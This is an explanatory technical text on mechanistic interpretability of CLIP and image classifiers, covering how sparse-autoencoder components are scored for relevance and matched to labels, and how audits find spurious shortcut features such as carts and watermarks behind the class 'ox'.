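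They then trained one sparse autoencoder on the contributions and another on the activations. Each produced groups of channels that tend to act together, called modes. For each class, they took the contribution mode and the activation mode most closely correlated with it and removed each mode's most heavily weighted channels. In ResNet-50, destroying the network's ability to recognise the class required removing fewer channels with contribution modes than with activation modes. For the class "black widow", removing two per cent of the channels cut accuracy sharply and left other classes largely unaffected.

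The ViT-B result is more relevant to CLIP's encoders, which are also Vision Transformers. In the vectors that pass from block to block, the activation modes correlated with the classes more strongly than the contribution modes did. Yet removing the channels identified from the activation modes was less effective, and in the deeper half of the network it harmed other classes more than the intended one. Melander and colleagues conclude that the most active features in late layers carry information about a class while working against it, and they compare these features to inhibitory neurons that suppress the feature they respond to. A search by activation would have ranked these features highest.

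ViT-B's channels are neurons, not SAE components, and a neuron's zero value doesn't mean a pattern is absent. Melander and colleagues also found removal less effective in ViT-B than in ResNet-50, and they suspect that summing over image patches doesn't suit how a transformer organises information. The result is consistent with the odd first step in ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, but it doesn't show how common such components are in CLIP.

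In their timings, Integrated Gradients with 10 points took 4.1 hours to compute contributions for 50,000 images at all 16 ResNet-50 layers, while a variant of activation times gradient took 1.3 hours. Integrated Gradients therefore took about three times as long, though one might expect ten times as long with 10 points. This makes the usual objection that it is slow less serious.

### Association and intervention in language models

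Language models provide the most direct comparison between gradients and evidence from activations. Researchers usually find SAE components for a behaviour by looking for ones whose activations vary with the behaviour across many prompts. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examine whether this variation predicts the effect of removing the component. They used GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer, on 11 tasks that included recalling capital cities and subtracting two-digit numbers.

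They predicted the effect of setting each component to zero in two ways, using the gradient and using a linear probe. The probe here is a line fitted across prompts, relating a component's activation to the model's output. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17 to 35 per cent.

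The probe's figure is worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a miss. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero for any component that is inactive there. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected components had a probe prediction of roughly zero but a non-negligible gradient estimate. This kind of miss can't occur in CLIP, because its class token is a single vector. In Llama, only four per cent of the components had this mismatch, and the probe still did no better than 35 per cent, though on just 23 components.

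Co-occurrence does cause errors in CLIP too. Suppose that two components always have the same activation but only the second affects the output. A probe on the first predicts the full effect, but removing the first doesn't change the output. In CLIP, the two might represent a dog and the leash that nearly always appears with it. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the representation in a direction in which the observed prompts never varied, no statistic computed from those prompts' activations and outputs can in general determine its effect. The gradient can supply the missing information because it comes from the network's own computation. Raw activation is weaker evidence than any of these statistics, since it doesn't involve the output.

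In one of their examples, a smaller change to the model's internal vector had a larger effect on its output. Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish". Removing the component that ranked first on an association measure called FDFI barely changed this probability. Removing the component ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although it changed the internal vector only a quarter as much. One backward pass predicted both outcomes fairly closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it can't be treated as a test.

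The same pattern appears when the task is to choose a component. Guo and colleagues pushed each component by its maximum activation and noted which one changed the output most. The gradient had ranked that component first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, against three for FDFI and one for the probe. But when they pushed components by five times the maximum activation, the true effect differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half the estimate's size for most components. Setting a component to zero stays well within the range where the estimate held up.

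*Beyond Input Activations* (2025) introduces GradSAE, which weights the activations of SAE components in language models by their gradients. On average, only 18 per cent of the components ranked highest by activation also ranked highest by gradient-weighted activation. This figure doesn't transfer to CLIP, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many components are active. With 64 active components, for example, two unrelated selections of ten would share 16 per cent on average.

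### The opposite shortcut: sensitivity without activation

One can also drop a component's activation and keep only the gradient of the output with respect to it. This gradient, called sensitivity, measures how much the output would change if slightly more of the component were present, so it can be large even for a component that the image doesn't contain. Logit Lens goes further and leaves out the image as well.

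Gu and colleagues compared sensitivity with attribution in DINOv3, a vision encoder without a text encoder. They used the activation of a single SAE component of the class token as the output and looked for the image-patch components that drove it. They computed attribution as the absolute value of activation times slope, summed over the patches with the largest gradients. For one class-token component in a dataset of bird photographs, the eight patch components with the highest attribution ranked 3rd, 146th, 20th, 51st, 71st, 37th, 99th and 203rd by sensitivity.

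The mismatch arises because the patch SAE has 16,384 components, of which about 32 are active in any one patch. When Gu and colleagues selected the 128 most sensitive components, 96 per cent of them were inactive in every selected patch. Pushing the representation along these directions at first produced a slightly stronger response than using components chosen by attribution, but the response levelled off sooner as the push grew. When many components were selected, the push also changed more of the non-target class-token components.

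Pushing along the components with the highest attribution changed the target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active components. Part of the gap is due to larger pushes along the high-attribution components, but relative to the size of the push, their effect was still about ten times as large. Evidently, a component can be active without being influential. However, the experiment didn't rank components by activation alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the advantage such a ranking would capture. In the bird example, the two most active of the eight listed components also had the highest attribution, but those eight were selected using a score that includes activation.

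### Choosing a score for the task

Activation is good enough for shortlisting components before anyone has chosen a prompt. It safely rules out components that are weak even in their own top-activating images, because the upper bound on their relevance is low for every text. The remaining components also tend to be easier to interpret. Some will affect no prompt that anyone would write, so inspecting them wastes time but does no other harm. A low threshold is advisable because, if two class names score within 0.01 of each other, a component with an upper bound of 0.02 may determine which one wins. A component's presence on the shortlist is not evidence that CLIP relies on it for any particular prediction.

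Once there is a prompt, there is little reason to use activation as the final ranking, because Act×Grad takes little more computation and adds the sign of each feature's effect. The case for Act×Grad is even stronger for a classifier with a few fixed outputs, such as the skin lesion classifier, because the possible questions are few and known in advance. It is strongest for comparisons between two prompts, since activation is identical for both and can't explain why one scored higher.

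To find the components that matter for a whole class, the average should be taken over images of that class. If no such images exist, Logit Lens is the better choice, although some of the components it ranks highly may never be active in the images the model will process. Sensitivity suits problems such as predicting what someone could add to an image to raise its score for a given text. In that case, a component shouldn't be excluded just because it is inactive in the original image.

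## Measuring whether a component matches a label

Activation and relevance measure how much a component matters, but neither shows what the component represents. Dreyer and colleagues compute label alignment with Mobile-CLIP-S2, a lightweight CLIP-style network built for mobile devices. This labeller does not contribute to the predictions under study.

### From top-activating images to a label

The labeller's image encoder turns each top-activating image of component $j$ into an embedding, and the average of these embeddings, $\bar{x}_j$, stands for the component. The text encoder embeds every label $t$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{T}$, and also an empty prompt, $t_\varnothing$. Label alignment is the difference between two cosines:

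$$s_j(t) = \frac{\bar{x}_j\cdot t}{\|\bar{x}_j\|\,\|t\|} - \frac{\bar{x}_j\cdot t_\varnothing}{\|\bar{x}_j\|\,\|t_\varnothing\|}$$

The component gets the label with the highest score.

The procedure comes from SemanticLens (Dreyer et al.), which describes the averaging as a kind of smoothing. A fence that appears in only one picture has little effect on the average, but anything the pictures share remains, including things that merely accompany the feature.

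Label alignment and the Logit Lens score are both cosines with a text embedding. The Logit Lens score uses the component's direction, passed through the output step of the CLIP model under study, while label alignment uses the component's images, passed through a different model. The two scores can therefore differ. If a component points strongly towards the prompt "ox" in CLIP's own space but its top images show carts, its Logit Lens score for "ox" is high and its label alignment with "ox" is low.

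As a made-up example, suppose that the labeller's embeddings have only four entries, which stand for grass, oxen, whatever all photographs and captions share, and watermarks. The empty prompt is (0, 0, 1, 0), the label "grass" is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and the label "ox" is (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0). One component has two top-activating images, an empty meadow at (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and a meadow with an ox at (0.6, 0.48, 0.64, 0), so its average is (0.7, 0.24, 0.62, 0). Another component responds to watermarks, and its average is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8).

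| Component | Cosine with "grass" | Cosine with "ox" | Cosine with the empty prompt | Alignment with "grass" | Alignment with "ox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.965 | 0.584 | 0.642 | 0.323 | −0.058 |
| Watermark | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.600 | −0.240 | −0.240 |

The grass component gets the right label. The watermark component is further from both labels than from the empty prompt, so neither label describes it. Adding "watermark" to the vocabulary at (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) gives the watermark component an alignment of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 with the new label. Real cosines between images and texts, and the differences between those cosines, are much smaller than the ones in this example.

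### What the empty prompt adds

A cosine of 0.2 between images and a label is hard to interpret alone, because some images may lie closer than others to text of any kind. The cosine with the empty prompt estimates this general closeness, so alignment subtracts it. An alignment near zero means the label fits the images no better than the empty prompt, and a negative alignment means it fits worse. When SemanticLens places labels in a template such as "an image of a close up of …", it subtracts the cosine with the empty template, which also removes the influence of words like "image".

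Subtracting the empty template's cosine doesn't change which label scores highest for a single component, because the same amount is subtracted for every candidate. In SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues write that removing the empty template's influence leads to more faithful labels, but their ablation tests the effect of using a template at all, not of subtracting the empty one. The subtraction matters when one compares components or applies a threshold. Suppose one component has a cosine of 0.22 with "ox" and 0.20 with the empty template, and another has 0.20 and 0.12. The first has the higher cosine with "ox", but the second is the better match, with an alignment of 0.08 against 0.02.

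A single threshold isn't equally strict for every label. Scaling all vectors to length one turns the alignment into the dot product of the average image with the difference between the two text embeddings, so it can't exceed the length of that difference:

$$s_j(t) \le \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(t, t_\varnothing)}$$

A label's alignment can reach at most 0.45 if its text embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with that of the empty prompt, and at most 0.2 if the similarity is 0.98. A vague label whose embedding is close to that of the empty prompt will therefore score low even for images it describes correctly.

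The best alignment also tends to rise with the number of labels in the vocabulary. Zero is a sensible reference for one label chosen in advance, but among thousands of labels a few will probably score higher than the empty prompt by chance, so a positive best alignment is weak evidence of a real match. Dreyer and colleagues give a more useful reference for CLIP by computing how well ImageNet's class names align with test images of those classes. Compared with that reference, a large fraction of the components align only weakly with any label. One could also compute the best alignment for random sets of images to estimate how high it gets by chance.

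SemanticLens used a threshold of 0.025 for sorting neurons into categories and 0.01 for the neurons behind the class "ox". A neuron that scores 0.02 would have a label only in the second analysis.

### Low for the prompt or low for every label

*From What to How* defines a hidden concept as a component with high relevance and an alignment $s_j(t)$ below a threshold. In the formula, the same letter $t$ stands for the prompt in the relevance and for a label in the alignment, which allows two readings. One compares the component with the prompted class only, and the other with every label in the vocabulary:

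$$s_j(t_{\text{prompt}}) \le \tau \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} s_j(t) \le \tau$$

With the prompt "ox" and a threshold of zero, the grass component meets the first condition (−0.058) but not the second, because it matches "grass" (0.323). The watermark component meets both. If the prompted class is in the vocabulary, every component that meets the second condition also meets the first.

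The first condition suits a search for anything that isn't the class itself. It would flag a component for grass in a prediction of "ox", but it could also flag components for hooves or horns, which are a legitimate basis for the prediction. The second condition suits a search for features that nobody listed, so it misses every shortcut that is on the list. In the skin lesion classifier, for example, the labels of the most relevant components include "shades of red" and "shades of pink", which fit both a red lesion and the reddish skin around it. A component for the background can therefore count as labelled.

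Dreyer and colleagues apply the second condition in their experiments on CLIP, using as the vocabulary the class names of ImageNet-21k, which has many more categories than ImageNet-1k. Every unlabelled component meets this condition.

SemanticLens uses two lists of labels for each class, one valid and one spurious. For "ox", the valid list includes "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and the spurious list includes "palm tree" and "cart". A neuron's valid alignment is its highest score on the valid list, and its spurious alignment is its highest score on the spurious list. Ideally, every relevant neuron has a positive valid alignment and a negative spurious alignment. A person inspects the neurons that match neither list. This method can separate valid features such as horns from spurious ones such as grass, which the prompted class alone can't do, but someone has to write the lists.

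### Why alignment can be low

The simplest cause is a missing word. When Dreyer and colleagues examined the "ox" class of ResNet50v2, an image classifier, they started with more than 50 labels, from "horns" and "grazing" to "Hinduism". Some relevant neurons matched none of these better than they matched the empty prompt. Inspection of their images showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which occur alongside oxen in the training photographs. Once the researchers put these three on the spurious list, they could identify relevant neurons for all of them automatically. The neurons hadn't changed, only the vocabulary. (The paper gives the number 179 both to the neuron for Indian people and to a "long fur" neuron in the same layer, so that example is less certain than the other two.)

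The right label doesn't help if the labelling model can't detect the feature. A small general-purpose model may miss distinctions that a larger CLIP model detects, and it may perform poorly in a specialised field. For skin lesions, SemanticLens replaced Mobile-CLIP-S2 with a CLIP model trained for that domain. When a feature is small, the rest of the image can also influence the match, so SemanticLens crops each image to the region that activated the neuron.

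Labeller errors can also raise the alignment. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations or ambiguous language may affect Mobile-CLIP-S2. If it has learned to associate oxen with carts, as the model under study may have, a cart component will align with "ox" and the search will miss that component. The labeller is also a CLIP model trained on pairs of images and texts, so the two may well share such errors. A second labeller trained differently would make shared errors easier to detect.

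A component that mixes several patterns can score low even when the labeller recognises each of its images. In the four-entry example, half of a component's images might be pure grass at (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and half watermarks at (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Either half alone would have an alignment of 0.4 with its own label. Averaging the two gives (0.4, 0, 0.6, 0.4), which halves the entries that distinguish the patterns but keeps the 0.6 that all photographs share, so the alignment with each label is only 0.10. Adding a third pattern of the same kind lowers the alignment with each of the three labels to −0.04.

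The formula hides this because a cosine ignores the length of the average, and the length is what shows whether the images agree. If each image embedding has length one, similar images give an average with a length near one, and dissimilar images give a shorter one. Clarity, the average similarity among the top-activating images, recovers this information. For $n$ images with embeddings of length one,

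$$\text{clarity}_j = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\|\bar{x}_j\|^2 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Low alignment with high clarity suggests that the vocabulary lacks the right word, or that the labeller groups the images correctly but doesn't match them to the right name. Low alignment with low clarity suggests a mixture or an abstract pattern. To distinguish a mixture from an abstract pattern, SemanticLens divides a component's images into two clusters and calculates one minus the cosine between the clusters' summed embeddings. For the grass and watermarks example, this gives 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. One could then compute alignment separately for each cluster.

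Abstract patterns are the hardest to label, because the images that show them may have no object in common. VGG-16, an older image classifier, has neurons for grey or silvery textures, and Dreyer and colleagues attribute its low alignment scores to these neurons and to polysemantic ones. A label for the texture can be available and still score low, because the labeller's embedding may capture the objects in the images more strongly than their shared texture.

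### Labelling from annotations and from activation patterns

Other methods compare a component's activations with the presence of a concept across a whole dataset, instead of averaging its top images. Network Dissection uses hand-drawn outlines of each concept. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) introduces INVERT, which needs labelled images but no outlines (*CoSy*, 2024). For each concept, INVERT calculates the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every image with the concept activates the neuron more than every image without it. INVERT can also combine concepts into compound descriptions and test whether the match is statistically significant.

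INVERT doesn't depend on a labeller's idea of what an ox looks like, but it can assign only concepts that someone has annotated. The AUC is also poorly suited to sparse components. Suppose a component is active on a tenth of all dog images and on nothing else. Most comparisons are ties between two zeros, and counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.55. Label alignment would be high, because the top images all show dogs. The AUC correctly shows that the component doesn't detect dogs in general, but the alignment is more useful for naming an SAE component because it shows that the component responds to something about dogs.

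*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces the human annotations with a vision-language model that estimates how well each image matches each concept. It then selects the concept whose estimates best agree with the neuron's activations, as measured by a form of mutual information. This comparison gives images different weights, whereas SemanticLens either includes an image among the top images or leaves it out. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that the weighting makes CLIP-Dissect less sensitive to ambiguous images, and suggest improving SemanticLens with a weighted average.

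### Do the labels predict what activates a neuron?

Dreyer and colleagues tested the three methods in Supplementary Note D.4 of the SemanticLens paper. If a neuron's label is correct, new pictures of the labelled thing should activate the neuron strongly. For every label, they generated 40 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, and measured the neuron's average activation. They then rescaled the neuron's averages into scores, with the lowest average at 0 and the highest at 1. A labelling method's result is the average score of the labels it chose.

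The test covered the first 200 neurons in the last feature layer of five ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and three VGG networks. The labels came from ImageNet (1,000 classes), Broden (1,344 labels, including colours and textures) and Paco (531 labels, including object parts). Averaging the published scores over the five networks gives the following:

| Labelling method | Paco | Broden | ImageNet |
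|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| INVERT | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| SemanticLens | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

All three methods do much better than chance, but none is best on every dataset. SemanticLens leads on Paco, perhaps because cropping helps with small object parts. INVERT leads on ImageNet, where the labels are the classes the networks learned to recognise, but does poorly on Paco. On Paco and Broden, SemanticLens's labels fall only about halfway between the worst and the best available label, so they are useful hints, but the vocabulary often contained a better one.

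The choice of labeller and label wording affected scores modestly. Averaged over all networks and datasets, SemanticLens scored 0.542 with Mobile-CLIP-S2, 0.518 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.491 with a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public collection of web images. The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.03, so the order isn't certain. Removing the template around the label lowered the Mobile-CLIP-S2 score to 0.497. About 20 top images were enough for ResNets, but adding more images could make the labels worse for VGG networks, which fits the account of mixed neurons whose average image means little.

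The test is not very informative in early layers of ResNet50v2, because no label's pictures activate a neuron much more than any other label's. A random label scores about 0.5 in these layers, and SemanticLens reaches only 0.53 on Broden in the earliest layer tested. The rescaling hides this problem, because the best available label scores 1 even if it describes the neuron poorly.

More importantly for finding unlabelled components, the test scores only the label a method has chosen and doesn't check the decision that no label fits. A direct check would be to take components with a reliable label, delete that word and its synonyms from the vocabulary, and see whether the best remaining alignment drops below the threshold. If it stays high because a related word still matches, the search will miss unlabelled features that resemble something on the list. The three additions to the list for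 "ox" come close to this check, but they concern only one class. The test also used neurons of ordinary classifiers, so its figures may not hold for SAE components of CLIP's class token.

### Human annotations and edited images

More recently, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) evaluated SAEs on CLIP directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using human annotations instead of a labeller. The annotations come from CUB, which has bird photographs with 312 attributes such as bill shape, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with 80 types of object. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 components on the class token of CLIP ViT-L/14 and of DINOv2, a vision model without text.

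Klotz and colleagues recorded whether each component was active on each image and compared the result with the annotations using the F1 score, which is high only if the component is active on most images with the attribute and on few others. A component active on a tenth of the dog images and nothing else would get 0.18, so they let up to three components represent one attribute together. Their algorithm picks the best match, sets aside the images it covers, looks for a component that covers the remaining ones, and stops when the F1 score no longer improves. These groups consistently matched the annotations better than single components did. Larger dictionaries gave higher scores even for untrained SAEs, because more candidates produce more chance matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

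A match of this kind is still only a correlation. To test whether a component responds to the attribute itself, they made pairs of images that differ in one respect, using the image editor Flux2. The 2,933 bird pairs change one attribute, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, and the 2,534 COCO pairs remove one type of object. A group of components counts as active if any member is active. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change in the group matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the change in the group matched to the removed one. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

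$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

If the "spotted" group switches on and the "solid" group switches off in every pair, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. In COCO, objects only disappear, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is zero and the maximum score is 1. Scores on the two datasets therefore aren't comparable.

TAPAScore was near zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, as it should be. An older measure barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Like clarity, it relies on the similarity of the images that activate a component. Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole dictionaries, which its designers hadn't intended, but the result is still a reason not to treat clarity as proof that a component represents something real.

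A better match with the annotations didn't always mean a better response to the edits. For top-k SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of birds, matching improved up to 2,048 components, while TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Across all SAE configurations, the two measures were positively correlated on the bird pairs, but on the COCO pairs the correlation was near zero for groups of components and negative for single ones. A label can therefore fit a component's images well even when the component responds to something that usually accompanies the labelled thing. In one COCO example, the top four images for the component matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one showed no ball.

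The edits also sometimes switched on or off groups matched to attributes that they were supposed to leave alone. This happened in 21 per cent of cases on the bird pairs and 12 per cent on the COCO pairs. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it is still about one in five for birds. Faulty edits may explain part of the bird figure, since reviewers rejected about a tenth of the bird pairs in a blind check, even though an automatic filter had passed them.

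Human annotations have errors and gaps. Components matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange underparts, so plain "orange" would have been a more accurate label. The annotations correctly count those birds as negatives for "orange upperparts". Some birds with visibly striped breasts lacked the annotation for stripes.

These results give some reason for caution about the size of the dictionary in *From What to How*, which has 30,000 components with 64 active per image. Klotz and colleagues found that matching in a dictionary of 1,024 components was best with 16 to 32 active, and got worse above that. But they trained on birds and everyday scenes, and a dataset as varied as ImageNet may well support a larger dictionary. Matching also declined less as dictionaries grew on COCO, the more varied of their two datasets.

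## Selecting components: influential but unlabelled, or more influential than expected

After computing each component's relevance and label alignment, a researcher still has to decide which of the thousands to inspect. *From What to How* gives two selection rules, each of which can find faults that the other misses. The first selects components that strongly affect a prediction but match none of the expected labels. The second ignores labels and selects components that affect a prediction more than they usually do for that class.

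### High relevance with low alignment

The first rule puts one threshold on each score:

$$R_j(h,t)\ \ge\ \tau_{\mathrm{rel}}, \qquad s_j(t)\ \le\ \tau_{\mathrm{align}}$$

A component that passes both tests is a hidden concept, as defined earlier. Dreyer and colleagues do not recommend a general value for either threshold, and a value that suits one model or labeller may not suit another.

When the label is the prompt itself, the rule is stricter than it looks. Let $\rho_j$ be the component's size relative to the image vector and $c_j$ its overlap with the image embedding. Rearranging the formula for Act×Grad, again with LayerNorm's bias at zero, turns the first condition into

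$$\mathrm{LogitLens}_j(t)\ \ge\ \frac{\tau_{\mathrm{rel}}}{\rho_j} + y\,c_j$$

A component can therefore be highly relevant only if its own direction matches the prompt well enough in CLIP's output space. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.01, the image scores 0.25 and the component has an overlap of 0.1. If the component is a tenth as long as the image vector, it needs a Logit Lens score of 0.125. If it is a twentieth as long, it needs 0.225, which is nearly the score of the whole image.

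So CLIP and the labeller disagree about a component that passes both tests, like the cart component that CLIP matches to "ox" and the labeller doesn't. CLIP may have learned an association that the labeller lacks. But the labeller may instead have failed to recognise something legitimate, such as a hoof photographed from very close, or the top-activating images may be a poor guide to what the component responds to. Only the first explanation is a fault in CLIP, and the two scores don't distinguish it from the others, so somebody has to look at the images.

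The rule can miss shortcuts that the labeller has also learned, and it can miss others because of the top-activating images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which extends SemanticLens, warns that labelling methods of this kind may inherit spurious correlations from these images. For example, the top images for a component that responds to water might all show fish in water. The labeller would match it to "fish", and the component would count as labelled in every prediction of a fish.

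*Contrastive Semantic Projection* addresses this problem by comparing the top images with contrasting ones. An earlier method, FALCON, labels the images that activate a neuron strongly and those that activate it weakly, then deletes any label that appears in both sets. If the weakly activating images included fish on a market stall, "fish" would be deleted and "water" would remain. This approach is brittle because it keeps or deletes a whole label however well it fits, so the newer method builds the contrast into the alignment score itself. Neurons also often have no good description, and only about 20 per cent met FALCON's criteria for being explainable. In a network like that, low alignment alone would select most of the neurons, so the selection has to rely heavily on the relevance threshold.

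### The "ox" audit of a ResNet

Dreyer and colleagues tried this kind of selection in SemanticLens, on the image classifier ResNet50v2. It has fixed outputs and no text prompt, so they sorted its neurons with the two lists of labels described earlier, one valid and one spurious. The valid list for "ox" had 16 descriptions of the animal's body and coat. The spurious list had 19 entries, including "savanna", "mud", "wheel" and the three added after inspection: "Indian person", "palm tree" and "copyright watermark".

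They measured relevance with Concept Relevance Propagation and kept only neurons in the last feature layer whose highest relevance on the "ox" test images was at least 2.8 per cent. Because they used the highest value instead of the average, a single photograph with a watermark can keep the watermark neuron in the audit. This helps find rare shortcuts, but it also lets in neurons that mattered once by accident.

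Some of the remaining neurons matched valid descriptions such as "curved horns" and "short, rough fur", but others matched "cart", "palm tree" and "Indian person". The ResNet's decision was concentrated in a few neurons, the most relevant of which reached 60.8 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent in VGG-16, which was audited in the same way. VGG-16 also relied on carts and savanna, but not noticeably on palm trees, watermarks or Indian people.

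The neurons behind these three features also affect other classes. The one for Indian people is highly relevant to "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", the one for palm trees to "thatch", "bell cote" and "swim trunk", and the one for watermarks to "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". Deleting one of these neurons to repair the "ox" class would therefore also change predictions for the other classes it affects.

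To find out how much the shortcuts matter, Dreyer and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures that showed the spurious features but no ox. They then calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that the network gives a higher "ox" output to a random real ox photograph than to a random generated picture. The AUC stayed above 0.98 when the pictures showed only one feature (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart), but fell to 0.91 when they showed all three.

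In more than half of the combined scenes, "ox" was among the network's five most likely classes although no ox was visible. Testing each feature alone would have missed most of this effect. A real ox still scored higher than the fake scene in about nine pairs out of ten, but an AUC compares images with one another, whereas a classifier compares classes for a single image.

The VGG-16 results are a useful check on the audit. When the scene showed palm trees, the ResNet reacted much more strongly than VGG-16, as expected from the neurons the audit had found in each. When savanna replaced the palm trees, the AUC fell below 0.9 for both networks, and both had neurons for savanna. One weakness of the test is that carts and oxen may well appear together in Stable Diffusion's training photographs, so it could sometimes draw an ox nobody requested. Anyone repeating the test should check the pictures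 for this.

### Twenty-six more classes

Dreyer and colleagues then audited 26 more ImageNet classes, listing about 15 valid descriptions for each but no spurious ones. Every class had at least one relevant neuron that matched none of the valid descriptions. A neuron for snow contributed to "shovel", one for children to "screwdriver", and one for Black people to "steel drum". They mention the last as a possible fairness problem.

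The general result is weaker evidence than the examples. With only 15 descriptions of a shovel, some legitimate neurons will probably match none of them, so we should expect incomplete alignment even from a sound classifier. The lists also accept "running through snow" for a red fox and "open water view" for a pier, but treat snow as spurious for a shovel. Each choice is defensible, but together they show that whoever writes the list decides what counts as valid or spurious. The snow neuron is more convincing because readers can look at its images and judge for themselves.

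The number of neurons that match neither list also depends on the network. VGG-16 has many, partly because of its mixed neurons, and ResNet101v2 has fewer. In SemanticLens, more accurate and wider networks generally aligned better with the valid lists. A network may therefore have many unmatched neurons simply because they are hard to describe, rather than because it relies on shortcuts.

### Searching CLIP without a prompt

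CLIP has no fixed set of classes to audit, and Dreyer and colleagues applied the first rule using activation in place of relevance, without prompts or attribution. They started with the 17,455 components of ViT-L/14 that were active on at least 20 ImageNet training images, and kept those whose average activation on their top 20 images was above 3.0. Among these, they looked for components with low alignment to every class name in ImageNet-21k.

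The search found components for clip art, game renderings and US states, none of which is an ImageNet-21k class. Others respond to image captions, watermarks, car logos, electronics brands, and the letter O or the digit 0. Some respond to pairs of similar-looking objects. Most of these are kinds of picture or things printed on a picture, which a list of object names largely leaves out. A different vocabulary would have produced a different set of components. The search could not find patterns absent from ImageNet, because both the SAE's training images and the top-activating images came from ImageNet.

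Dreyer and colleagues describe the share of unexpected components as substantial but give no figure. They grouped the selected components by clarity, counting 0.6 and above as high and anything under 0.4 as low. The activation threshold had already selected for clear components, since clarity and activation on the top 20 images had a correlation of 0.75 across the usable components. Most components had low values of both. Clarity also rose, less steeply, with the number of images on which a component was active, contrary to the common assumption that the sparsest components are the easiest to interpret.

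These results show that CLIP represents these things strongly, but not that its score for any prompt depends on them. The threshold of 3.0 is specific to this SAE, because activations grow with the length of the vectors the model produces. A search of another model would need a new threshold, or could use the upper bound on relevance described earlier, which doesn't depend on that length.

### Relevance above the norm for a class

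The second rule starts from images of a known class. Each component has some relevance to the class name in each of these images, and from these values one computes the component's average relevance $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_j$. For a new image, the z-score expresses how far the component's relevance lies above that average:

$$z = \frac{R_j(h_{\text{test}},t)-\mu_j}{\hat\sigma_j}$$

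Dreyer and colleagues flag a component when $z$ exceeds 3. They ran the search on CLIP ViT-B/16 as follows:

1. Take every fifth image of the ImageNet-1k training set, which gives roughly 200 images per class.
2. For each class, compute the Act×Grad relevance of every component to the full class name, and record its mean and standard deviation over the class's own images.
3. Collect images from other classes that nevertheless score highly for this class name. The cut-off is the average score of the class's own images minus 1.5 standard deviations.
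4. In these images, flag every component with a z-score above 3 and at least 10 non-zero activations.
5. Have a person review the flagged components and their images.

The cut-off in the third step is fairly generous. If the scores of the class's own images are normally distributed, about 93 per cent of them lie above it, so an image from another class passes if it scores higher than roughly the lowest-scoring seven per cent.

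The word "crane" shows what this rule adds. ImageNet has one class for the bird and another for the machine. Suppose the prompt refers to the bird, and CLIP has a component for construction cranes. In photographs of birds, this component might have an average relevance of 0.0002 with a standard deviation of 0.001. In a photograph of a building site, its relevance might be 0.03, which gives a z-score of almost 30, so the second rule would flag it.

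The first rule would probably miss this component. Its relevance is high enough, but its top images show construction cranes, which the labeller will match to the word "crane". Its alignment is therefore high whether one compares it with the prompt or with the whole vocabulary. The label is correct for those images, but the word has two meanings and the label doesn't record which one the user had in mind.

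Longer labels would help. In SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues described the construction crane with phrases such as "long metal boom" and "steel cables", which don't fit the bird. If the bird's label were "a tall wading bird with long legs", the construction component would match it poorly and the first rule could select it. But the researcher would have to know about the ambiguity beforehand, and the search is meant to find ambiguities nobody has thought of.

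The second rule has the opposite weakness. It can miss a shortcut that appears in most of a class's images, because the shortcut's influence is then normal for that class. Suppose nearly every photograph in a class has a watermark, with an average relevance of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. An image of something else with the same watermark, at a relevance of 0.03, has a z-score of 1 and is not flagged, because the threshold is 0.05. A watermark that fills much of the picture can exceed this threshold, since it makes up a larger part of the image vector, but a typical watermark would not. The first rule can select the component as long as "watermark" is not in the vocabulary.

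### What a z-score of three means

The threshold of 3 comes from the normal distribution, in which only about one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. Dreyer and colleagues say the rule assumes that relevances are approximately normal, or that there are enough images for the central limit theorem to hold. The second condition is not enough, because the central limit theorem concerns averages over many images. A larger sample gives a more accurate $\mu_j$, but it doesn't change the distribution of the relevance in a single new image.

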